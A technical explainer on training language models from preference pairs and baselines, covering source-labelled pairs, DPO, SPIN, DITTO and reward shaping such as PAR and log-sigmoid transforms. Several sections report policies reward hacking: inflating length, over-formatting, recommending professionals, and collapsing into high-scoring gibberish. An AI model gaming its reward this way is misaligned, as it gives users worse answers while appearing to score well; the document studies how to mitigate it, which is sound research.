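For a given prompt, let μ(y) be the probability that a human writer gives answer y, and ν(y) the probability that the model does. Suppose that one of two answers, a and b, comes from each source, but their labels are missing. Either the human wrote a and the model wrote b, which has a probability proportional to μ(a)ν(b), or the reverse, with μ(b)ν(a). The log-odds that a is the human answer are therefore

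log [μ(a) / ν(a)] − log [μ(b) / ν(b)].

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)). Its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. "Better" here always means "human", so the predicted log-odds, r(a) − r(b), should equal the expression above for every pair. They do so if

r(y) = log [μ(y) / ν(y)] + a constant,

where the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, likewise note that a sufficiently flexible score trained on such pairs ranks answers by this log ratio. The reward is highest for text that a person is much more likely to write than the model is.

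The table shows what this means for four invented traits, assuming that they occur independently of each other.

| Trait | Share of model answers | Share of human answers | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 30% | 0.3% | −4.6 |
| Factual error | 10% | 5% | −0.7 |
| Dangerous advice | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Spelling mistake | 1% | 20% | +3.0 |

The stock phrase lowers the reward as much as six or seven factual errors, because it is 100 times as common in model answers as in human ones, while an error is only twice as common. An answer also gains 0.35 for lacking the phrase and 0.05 for lacking the error. An accurate answer with the phrase therefore scores 4.2 below an inaccurate answer without it, and the reward model gives the inaccurate one a 98.5% chance of being better. The reward does not depend on how harmful a trait is. Dangerous advice does not change the reward because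 humans and the model give it equally often, and a spelling mistake raises the reward.

The ratio measures quality in one special case, where human answers differ from the model's only in how good they are. If the human probability of each answer were the model's probability times a factor proportional to e^q, where q is the answer's quality, the log ratio would equal q plus a constant. But human writing also differs in length, formatting, vocabulary and much else.

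The problem is the label, not the human text. If people read and judged enough pairs, their choices would be sufficient to recover answer quality under the Bradley-Terry model, regardless of who wrote the answers. With limited data, a reward model might still use an answer's source as a shortcut for judging quality if readers usually preferred one source.

### Pairs of samples from one model

When both answers come from the same model, their origin can't predict the label. Someone has to judge them, and the reward depends on what the judge likes. Suppose readers don't mind the stock phrase but choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time. The phrase then doesn't change the reward, and an error lowers it by 1.4, twice as much as in the pairs labelled by source. The judges' biases, such as a taste for long answers, still affect the reward.

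Training on human feedback usually relies on comparisons between model outputs. Liu and colleagues explain that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But the pairs contain only what the model can already write. If it produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, only about one pair in 500 includes a correct proof. If it invents a source in every answer, none of the reward model's training pairs includes an answer without one. A human-written example could supply the missing kind of answer in both cases.

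When the two responses in a pair come from different models, their features can again reveal which source wrote each one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The older model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and recommends checking the latest sources. The user prefers GPT-4's answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. From many pairs like this, a reward model could learn to favor correct facts, or merely GPT-4's style.

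### Choosing sources that differ mainly in quality

Developers can keep the cheap labels and look for two sources that have more in common than a person and a model. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, tried this with demonstrations written by GPT-4, so their "expert" text was not human. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on demonstrations of harmless answers and Gemma 2B on demonstrations of helpful ones, then trained reward models on three kinds of pairs labelled by source:

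| Labelled better | Labelled worse | Differences unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Untuned model | Large |
| Demonstration | Fine-tuned model | Larger relative to the quality gap |
| Fine-tuned model | Untuned model | Small |

They also trained a reward model on an existing dataset of human preferences. Each reward model then picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and independent reward models scored the picks. The pairs without demonstrations gave the best results of the three, and matched or beat the human preference data. GPT-4 also compared the picks from the reward model trained on these pairs with those from the one trained on human preferences. Counting ties as half a win, the former won 60% of comparisons on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness.

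Sun and van der Schaar attribute the weaker results of the other two pairings to reward hacking, because a reward model can tell demonstrations from model text by verb choice or format. They infer this from the lower scores and did not test which features the reward models relied on.

The probability ratio suggests why demonstrations are a particularly poor match for the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning cuts the rate of factual errors from 10% to 6%, while the demonstrations stay at 5%, an error lowers the reward by only 0.2 instead of 0.7. A quirk that fine-tuning failed to remove still lowers it by as much as before. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untuned one removes such quirks from the reward, since both models share them. Style can still affect the reward, however. If fine-tuning reduced the stock phrase from 30% of answers to 3%, the phrase would still lower the reward by 2.3.

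#### How good the better answer must be

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that leaving out the exemplar often matters little, even if it is the best text available, because a policy can learn more from the difference between the two answers in a pair than from the quality of the better one. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. For each prompt, they took answers from two small models of the same family and labelled the larger model's answer as better.

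| Training pairs | Better model's own average score | Policy's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o chose the best answers for the original Tülu 3 pairs from a pool that included answers from much larger models. It rated those answers 4.44 out of 5 on average and Qwen 2.5 3B's answers 3.98, yet the weaker pairs trained the policy about as well. Just over a third of the gain from the weaker pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where style can affect the score, but mathematics scores also rose substantially.

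Labelling by source works here because the two models are similar and size predicts quality fairly well. GPT-4o agreed with the label on 80.5% of the pairs, and replacing the labels with GPT-4o's verdicts gave a similar average, 62.9.

To separate the two influences, Geng and colleagues trained the policy on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The better answer's quality had little further effect once it came from a model about as good as the policy, but it did matter below that level, which fits the small gain from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Pairs that set the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model against the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse despite the gap in ratings. Geng and colleagues suspect that training on these pairs lowered the probability of answers that were better than the policy's own.

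These experiments weaken the case for using a human exemplar simply because it is the best text available. They don't show that exemplars are useless, because they didn't include any. An exemplar is harder to replace when weak models all fail a task in the same way, because pairs of their outputs then contain no difference to learn from.

#### How training exaggerates a difference

Geng and colleagues also showed that a policy can learn to use a feature far more than either answer in its training pairs does. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone reduced the average to 4.4. When both answers in each pair had the same number of headings, DPO hardly changed the average.

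The ratio helps to explain this. DPO uses β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] as its reward, where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the pull towards π₀. Setting this equal to the best-fitting reward for pairs labelled by source gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [probability under the better source / probability under the worse source]^(1/β).

If the starting model supplies the worse answers and β is 1, the ideal policy copies the human distribution. At β = 0.1, the ratio of an answer's human probability to its model probability is raised to the tenth power. If the sources differ only in factual errors, which appear in 10% of model answers and 5% of human ones, the ideal policy makes errors in fewer than one answer in 10,000. If they differ only in spelling mistakes, which appear in 1% of model answers and 20% of human ones, almost every answer from the ideal policy contains one. Real training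 stops well short of this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction for every difference between the sources, whether or not the change is wanted.

### When resembling the demonstrator is the goal

Some methods explicitly aim to make a policy's answers resemble those in a dataset. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which trains a policy to prefer the answers in a fine-tuning dataset to its own samples. The trained policy then generates the samples for the next round. Chen and colleagues interpret the score that SPIN gives a text as the degree of belief that the text comes from the dataset. They prove that training reaches its optimum only when the policy's distribution matches the data's, at which point every answer gets the same score.

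SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from the model's earlier fine-tuning data. Further ordinary fine-tuning on that data brought no improvement or made the model worse. Chen and colleagues call the data, which comes from UltraChat, human-annotated, but ChatGPT wrote the conversations.

In one of their training pairs, the answers differ in both quality and origin. The question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The policy's answer states that 55% use cars and 23% use public transport, while the dataset's answer begins "I don't have access to current data" and suggests buses. Preferring the dataset's answer could teach the policy not to invent statistics, or to open with a disclaimer.

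Training a model to match the data also limits how good its answers can get. On Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness task, the demonstrations scored 1.70, while the fine-tuned model scored 1.79 before SPIN and 1.77 after three rounds of it. Picking the best of ten answers with their own reward model gave 2.17, although this takes ten attempts per prompt.

Treating human text as a ceiling is not a problem when someone wants a model to write as they do. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for this purpose. It needs fewer than ten examples of a person's writing, such as emails or blog posts, and treats each as better than anything the model produces. When the goal is to sound like that person, this label is almost true by definition. A stock phrase the person never uses is a real fault, so the large penalty for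 it is appropriate.

DITTO could overfit because it trains on so few examples, so it samples new answers as the policy changes and builds many comparisons from each example. About 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the current policy's, and 20% compare it with text from earlier versions. In the other 10%, DITTO ranks text from a later version of the policy above text from an earlier one. With Mistral 7B on texts by particular authors, DITTO's win rate averaged 11 percentage points above that of fine-tuning on the examples and 20.2 points above SPIN's. In a test with 16 people and their own email tasks, its win rate was 12 points above that of fine-tuning. Shaikh and colleagues also found that people had to give about a tenth as many examples as pairwise preferences.

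For general helpfulness, results with pairs labelled by source are mixed. Sun and van der Schaar found that DPO worked better on demonstrations paired with the untuned model's samples than on human preference data. Wiliński and colleagues tried similar pairs with demonstrations from GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model. The model trained with DPO alone won 46.9% of decided comparisons with the original model, no better than chance. When they fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations first, the win rate was 82.0% with DPO and 79.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

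### Judging pairs of another kind

A reward model trained on human exemplars and model samples is often used later to rank two model samples, either to select an answer or to reward a policy. The features that distinguished human from model text may be of little use for this. Extending the invented example shows how much the ability to tell the sources apart can differ from the ability to rank model samples. Suppose there are either one or ten independent stock phrases, each appearing in 30% of model answers and 0.3% of human ones, and that factual errors still appear in 10% of model answers and 5% of human ones.

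| Number of stock phrases | Picks the human answer over the model's | Picks the accurate one of two model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 79% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

The second column covers pairs of model answers in which exactly one has an error. With ten phrases, the reward model identifies an answer's source almost perfectly. But two model answers usually contain different numbers of phrases, and one extra phrase affects the score more than the error does. The reward model can therefore be accurate on held-out training pairs and still judge poorly between two model answers, which is the comparison that matters.

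Wiliński and colleagues come close to measuring this mismatch. They trained a simple classifier to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, using eight features that included length, topic, and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for answers aimed at adults and 91% for those aimed at children. They then used it to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B and compared each pick with one chosen at random from the other 15.

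The picks won 58.2% of the decided comparisons, or 57% counting each tie as half a win. Picks from a classifier that shared the judge's preferences would have won nearly all the decided comparisons. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which could be chance. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were too alike for choosing among them to make much difference, which would lower the win rate even for a good reward model. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training pairs.

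Conversely, a reward model trained only on model answers has to extrapolate when it scores a human exemplar. For example, if every answer in its training data used headings and bullet points, the data included no comparisons with plain paragraphs.

Training the policy changes its answers, which can create a mismatch where none existed. Wiliński and colleagues used their classifier as the reward for a fine-tuned Qwen model. When they kept the classifier fixed, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because longer answers had looked more like demonstrations. The demonstrations themselves averaged 532 tokens. The classifier then ranked a demonstration above a policy answer only 7.6% of the time. The policy won 58.1% of decided comparisons with the original model, down from 79.0% before this training. When the researchers kept refitting the classifier to the policy's recent answers,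 length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

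## How the baseline enters the reward

A developer can use a preference model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer according to how it compares with a baseline answer to the same prompt. There are several ways to turn the comparison into a reward. With some, replacing the baseline with a much better or worse answer doesn't change the expected result of training, while with others it changes which prompts the policy learns from and how far it moves from the starting model.

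### When the choice of baseline makes no difference

The simplest method scores the policy's answer and the baseline's answer with a scalar reward model, then subtracts the baseline's score from the policy's. Suppose the policy has two possible answers to a prompt, scoring 5 and 3. Their rewards are 3 and 1 against a baseline that scores 2, and −5 and −7 against one that scores 10. The better answer's reward is 2 higher in both cases.

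Only this lead affects the expected update in policy-gradient training. The update for a prompt is the average, over the policy's answers, of

(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where b is the baseline's score and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make answer y more likely. The baseline contributes −b times the average of ∇ log π(y | x). This average is always zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and no change can raise them all. The baseline's score therefore drops out, as long as it doesn't depend on which answer the policy gave. It can differ between prompts, and it can come from an answer drawn at random.

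A KL penalty doesn't change this. The policy with the highest average reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Subtracting b from every reward divides every term by e^(b/β), a factor that cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested the subtraction on its own in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and found that it did not change the results of training.

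Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, nevertheless report gains from a similar method. Before training, they sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model and score them. The *contrastive reward* is the score of the policy's answer minus the average of those scores. They used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. On harmlessness prompts, it won 32.4% of comparisons with a policy trained by ordinary PPO, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and people decided those where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. On a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the win rate over ordinary PPO was 54.4%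 according to one independent reward model and 77.2% according to another.

Less noisy updates could explain some of the improvement, and averaging over more baseline answers should reduce the noise further. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 2.9 percentage points with one baseline answer per prompt, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. With only about 100 prompts, these differences could be due to chance.

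Shen and colleagues also rescale the contrastive reward so that its running average matches that of the original reward. If the original rewards average 6 and the contrastive ones 1.5, the rescaling multiplies every difference in reward between answers by four, which has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by four. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty.

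The baseline also cancels if the reward is the log-odds of beating it, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use log-odds to get scores from a model that can only compare two answers. They draw one answer at random from the starting model, assign it a score of 0, and score every other answer by its log-odds of beating that one. They then draw 64 candidates from the starting model and accept each with probability

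e^((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. When they have eight, they label pairs of them with the comparison model and train the policy on the pairs. The accepted answers approximate samples from the best policy under the KL penalty. A different baseline would shift r and r_max equally.

On Reddit summaries, a PaLM 2 judge preferred the trained policy's output to the summaries used for fine-tuning 71.9% of the time. The figure was 69.0% when the pairs came directly from the starting model and 67.7% when the policy learned from existing human preference data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not test other baselines, and the baseline cancels less reliably in practice than in theory. If the baseline is very poor, the comparison model might give two good candidates win probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99%. With β at 0.5, as in the experiments, the first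 candidate would be 1% as likely to be accepted as the second, but the model is very unlikely to have learned to measure such a small difference.

### Win probabilities as rewards

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the probability p that the policy's answer beats a stored answer to the same prompt, averaged over both orders of presentation. The baseline no longer cancels, because it affects p and therefore the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p). If the policy's answers to a prompt differ little in score, the expected gradient on that prompt is about p(1 − p) times what it would be if the reward were the score itself.

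This factor is 0.25 when the policy and the baseline are level and 0.045 when the policy is 3 units ahead or behind. A prompt with a gap of 3 then influences training less than a fifth as much as an evenly matched prompt. The baseline therefore weights prompts in training much as it does in an average win rate.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best policy for a fixed baseline under a KL penalty:

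π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(P(y beats the baseline | x)/β).

If the baseline is a distribution of answers, P is the average probability of beating one of them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to separate the effects of the baseline and the KL reference policy. Training starts from the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that the baseline determines.

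Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, one scoring 0 and the other 2, and β is 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the better answer.

| Baseline's score | Weaker answer's win probability | Better answer's win probability | Better answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 73% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 73% |

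With the baseline at 0, the difference in reward is 0.381, which multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^3.81, or about 45. With the baseline at 4 or −2, the difference is 0.101, which multiplies the odds by only 2.75. If the scores themselves were the rewards, the best policy would give the better answer almost every time, whatever the baseline.

With the baseline at 4, lowering β to about 0.027 would bring the share back to 98%. But the same β normally applies to every prompt. If the baseline is 4 units ahead on some prompts and level on others, a β low enough for the first group lets the policy move much further from the starting model on the second.

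A stored answer also complicates PPO's value function, which predicts the expected reward, because the reward now depends on a text that the policy doesn't see. Xu, Zuo and colleagues tried showing the stored answer to the value function, and also hiding it and training the value function on a separate scalar reward. They worry that showing it misdirects the policy, because the two models then have different information. In principle, an accurate value function that sees the stored answer does not bias the expected update, since the text is fixed before the policy writes anything. Hiding the stored answer makes the reward harder to predict.

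### The logarithm of the win probability

Using log p instead of p as the reward preserves the training signal on prompts where the policy is far behind the baseline. The slope of log p is 1 − p, which approaches zero only when the policy is far ahead.

| Policy's score minus baseline's | Slope of win probability | Slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
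| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

In the example with two answers, the best policy now gives the better answer over 99.9% of the time with the baseline at 4 and 99.7% with the baseline at 0, but still only 75% with the baseline at −2. A very strong baseline makes log p almost equal to the score gap, so training is nearly the same as with the unmodified scores.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out a general objective in which the developer chooses how to transform the win probability. Leaving the probability unchanged gives the objective behind IPO. Taking the log-odds gives the same optimum as DPO if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and the baseline cancels again. The logarithm of the probability behaves like the log-odds when the policy usually loses to the baseline, and like the probability itself when the policy usually wins.

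Wang and colleagues derive the logarithm by defining a good answer as one that the judge would prefer to the baseline. They want the trained policy to write what the starting model would write if it gave only good answers. When β is 1, the best policy for the reward log p does this exactly. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the starting model until an answer beats the baseline. When β is 0.1, an answer would have to win ten independent comparisons in a row. The weaker answer in the example would do this 0.1% of the time against the baseline at 0, and the better one 28% of the time.

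The reward is then

log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, baseline)),

which Wang and colleagues call the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. For helpfulness, they set the baseline at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. This is a demanding standard, but one that the starting model already reaches on about one attempt in seven. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that".

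Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on conversations from Anthropic and compared the transformed reward with the unmodified one at many strengths of the KL penalty. The transformed reward had the higher win rate at every distance from the starting model, whether the judge was a larger PaLM 2 model or a separate reward model. Without a baseline for each prompt, the transformation did worse than the unmodified reward. This version used log σ(r), which amounts to comparing every answer with an imaginary one that scores 0. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the imaginary answer may be far too good on one prompt and far too bad on another.

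When a policy has several goals, the baselines also affect the balance between them. Adding the logarithms of an answer's chances of beating the helpfulness and harmlessness baselines rewards answers that are likely to beat both. For example, an answer with a 90% chance of beating each baseline has the same total log-odds as one with chances of 45% and 99%, so adding the log-odds would reward them equally. Adding the logarithms of the chances favours the first by a factor of 1.8 when β is 1, because its chance of beating both baselines is 81%, compared with 45% for the second. Lowering the baseline for one goal makes that goal easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other.

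### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. The division cancels most of the p(1 − p) factor when the answers have similar scores. Suppose three answers score 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2:

| Baseline's score | Win probabilities | Rewards after GRPO's adjustment |
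|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.0%, 50.0%, 55.0% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0 | 94.3%, 95.3%, 96.1% | −1.26, 0.07, 1.19 |

The weaker baseline compresses the win probabilities into less than a fifth of the range, but the adjusted rewards are almost the same. But the division also magnifies noise. Random variation of a percentage point in the judge's probabilities hardly matters against the baseline at 3, while against the baseline at 0 it is about as large as the differences between neighbouring answers.

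The baseline still matters when the answers differ widely. If three answers score 0, 3 and 6, a baseline at 0 gives adjusted rewards of −1.41, 0.60 and 0.80, so training mainly discourages the worst answer and makes the middle one more likely. A baseline at 6 gives −0.80, −0.60 and 1.41, so training mainly encourages the best answer and makes the middle one less likely.

### Preference As Reward

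Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose *Preference As Reward* (PAR) in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. A scalar reward model scores the policy's answer and one or more baseline answers from the starting model. PAR subtracts each baseline score from the policy's score, applies the sigmoid function σ to each difference, and averages the results to get the reward. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so a typical difference is near 0 at first, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope falls as the policy's scores rise above the baseline scores.

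In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples with a low KL penalty weight of 0.005. After one pass through the data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy's answers to AlpacaEval's prompts with the starting model's answers.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate over the starting model | Average answer length |
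|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile baseline | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's answers averaged 899 in length. The 0.1% for the unshaped score reflects a collapse late in training, when the reward kept rising while the answers became useless. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does much less for the best policy reached during a run. Its main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

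Most of this benefit seems to come from bounding the reward. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which requires no baseline answer, came within four points of PAR. Over a second training pass, however, the win rate with rescaling declined while PAR's stayed high.

The comparison with the log-sigmoid reward may be unfair. If the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on each prompt, an average answer starts about 1 unit below the 85th percentile, and the log-sigmoid's slope for that answer is 0.74. PAR's slope is 0.25 for an answer that scores the same as its baseline. The same KL weight would therefore restrain the log-sigmoid policy only about a third as strongly as the PAR policy at the start of training. Wang and colleagues varied the KL weight and got much better results with the log-sigmoid.

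One baseline answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. Applying σ to the score without any baseline answer worked substantially worse, as Wang and colleagues also found for the logarithm. The baseline seems to matter mainly because it puts each prompt's scores on the steep part of σ, and a single answer from the starting model is enough for that.

Results on other models were less uniform. On a dataset of helpfulness conversations, PPO with the unshaped reward collapsed on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR remained stable on both. Qwen3 4B did not collapse with either reward. PAR made less difference under GRPO, where Qwen3 4B reached a win rate of about 84% with the unshaped reward and 81% with PAR. Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by making the value function easier to train, and GRPO doesn't have one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another likely reason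 for the smaller difference, because it undoes much of PAR's scaling.

Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers to check the automated judge, GPT-5-nano. One preferred the PAR-trained policy's answer in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, counting each tie as half a win. The judge preferred it in 68.5%.

### Saturation as a guard against reward hacking

Xu, Zuo and colleagues argue that saturation discourages reward hacking because a policy gains little by raising its score on prompts where it is already far ahead. Reward models also tend to be least reliable at high scores. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 80%, but further increases were a weaker sign of actual quality. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the unmodified scores, it learned to format answers as lists and to recommend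 seeing a doctor, lawyer or other professional. The log-sigmoid reward substantially reduced both behaviors.

The reward saturates gradually, however. At a win probability of 80%, the slope is 0.16, nearly two thirds of its maximum, so PAR continues to reward higher scores well after they stop reliably indicating better answers. A trick that raises an answer's score from the baseline's level to 3 units above it increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.95.

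The protection also depends on the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues trained one policy on unshaped scores, and when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced gibberish that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Suppose a reward model scores such gibberish 10 units above the baseline and a sensible answer 2 units above it, and the starting model writes the gibberish once for every million sensible answers.

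| Reward | β | Gibberish per sensible answer in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | about 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Win probability | 0.1 | about 3 in a million |
| Win probability | 0.005 | about 22,000 |

Using the win probability cuts the gibberish's advantage from 8 to 0.12. That is small enough for a moderate KL penalty to control, but not for a very weak one. Real training usually stops long before it reaches the best policy, which may be why PAR worked with a KL weight of 0.005.

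Because saturation shrinks differences in reward, it acts much like a stronger KL penalty. With a KL weight of 0.005, PAR restrains the policy about as much as a weight of 0.02 on the unshaped score when the policy's output scores the same as the baseline, and 0.11 when it scores 3 units higher. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL weight on the unshaped score from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. But Wang and colleagues' transformed reward performed better even at the same KL divergence, which suggests that saturation does more than strengthen the penalty. Saturation directs training towards prompts on which the policy still does badly, while a larger KL weight restrains the policy on every prompt.

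The drawback of saturation is that once the policy is far ahead of its baseline, real improvements earn less additional reward, just as tricks do. When the reward is the win probability, the signal also fades on prompts where the policy is far behind, which are often the prompts with the most to learn. Fu and colleagues tested a reward curve that was nearly flat at first and became steep only after the policy had gained 3 units, much as if the baseline were too strong. The policy improved more slowly early on and still hacked the reward later.

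The loss is worse when the judge returns only a win or a loss. If each answer has a 5% chance of beating the baseline, all eight answers in a GRPO group will lose together 66% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Against an evenly matched baseline, all eight get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. Taking the logarithm doesn't help when the verdicts are identical, so the developer needs a weaker baseline, more answers per prompt or a judge that returns probabilities.

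## How good and how steady a fixed training baseline should be

A developer who rewards a policy for beating a stored answer has to decide how good that answer should be. If it is far too weak or far too strong, the reward barely changes when the policy improves. The stored answers can also vary in quality from prompt to prompt, so the same reward can correspond to policy answers of different quality. Two research groups, one at ByteDance and one at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, have trained policies against stored answers of different quality.

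### The best of n samples

Xu, Zuo and colleagues reward the policy with its probability of beating a stored answer, which they call the "ground truth". This answer is the best of n samples from the starting model, as scored by a scalar reward model. They would have preferred to have people write the best possible answer, but this would have limited the size of the training set. They also expect the preference model to judge more reliably when both answers come from similar models.

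On a 70-billion-parameter in-house model, this method scored 52.3 on internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. The method changes the reward model as well as adding a baseline, so this comparison doesn't show how much the baseline contributed. To study the baseline, the researchers trained a smaller model several times with different stored answers. The last column of the table below gives their results. The two middle columns give values in standard deviations from the average answer, calculated by assuming that the scalar model's scores for the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution.

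| Stored answer | Average score | Spread across prompts | Overall result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | −1.16 | 0.7 | 40.1 |
| One random sample | 0 | 1.0 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 1.16 | 0.7 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 2.04 | 0.5 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 2.16 | 0.5 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 41.2 |

Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the rise to the quality and steadiness of the stored answers. When a stored answer is good, the policy can progress from losing to winning against it, which changes the reward more than winning by a larger margin does. When the stored answers are steady, meaning equally good on every prompt, a given reward means the same thing across prompts. They attribute the decline after 30 to the scalar model, which may give its highest scores to answers it overrates.

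The best and worst of five are equally steady, so the 0.6 points between them measure the effect of quality alone. A random sample is better on average than the worst of five, so if only quality mattered, training against it would have scored between 40.1 and 40.7. It scored 39.2, which supports the explanation based on steadiness. But the evidence is thin, because training against the worst of five did better on reasoning, mathematics and language, while training against the random sample did better on coding, knowledge and instruction following.

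The decline after 30 is even less certain. Going from the best of 30 to the best of 50 raises the stored answer's score by only about 0.2 standard deviations, a very small change to explain a loss of half a point. Most of the loss comes from the reasoning score, which fell from 43.3 to 39.9 while mathematics and instruction following improved. The reasoning score had also jumped by 2.6 points between the best of 10 and the best of 15, so it seems to vary a lot by chance. If the decline is real, the stored answers may have become too strong. People could test this by comparing the best-of-50 answers with the best-of-30 answers. If they saw no improvement, the scalar model's errors would be the more likely cause.

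All the differences are small, and the researchers report one result per setting, with no spread across training runs. The models and test sets are in-house, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The rise from one random sample to the best of 30 is still fairly convincing, because five results would be in increasing order by chance only 1 time in 120.

### Steadiness and the value function

An uneven baseline can make rewards harder to predict for PPO's value function (or critic). Suppose the policy writes equally well on two prompts, but the stored answer is weak on the first and strong on the second, so the policy's rewards average 0.9 and 0.1. A value function that doesn't take the stored answers as input might predict 0.5 for both. Training would then treat nearly every answer to the first prompt as a success and nearly every answer to the second as a failure. If the value function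 does take the stored answers as input, it can learn to predict 0.9 and 0.1.

Despite their worry that this access would misdirect the policy, Xu, Zuo and colleagues found that it helped:

| Category | Value function reads the stored answer | Value function does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.5 | 36.8 |
| Mathematics | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Knowledge | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Language | 59.5 | 57.2 |
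| Instruction following | 38.0 | 38.4 |

In five of the six categories, the gain is about as large as the range of overall results in the best-of-n experiment. A developer using PPO might therefore benefit as much from giving the value function the stored answer as from choosing a better answer to store.

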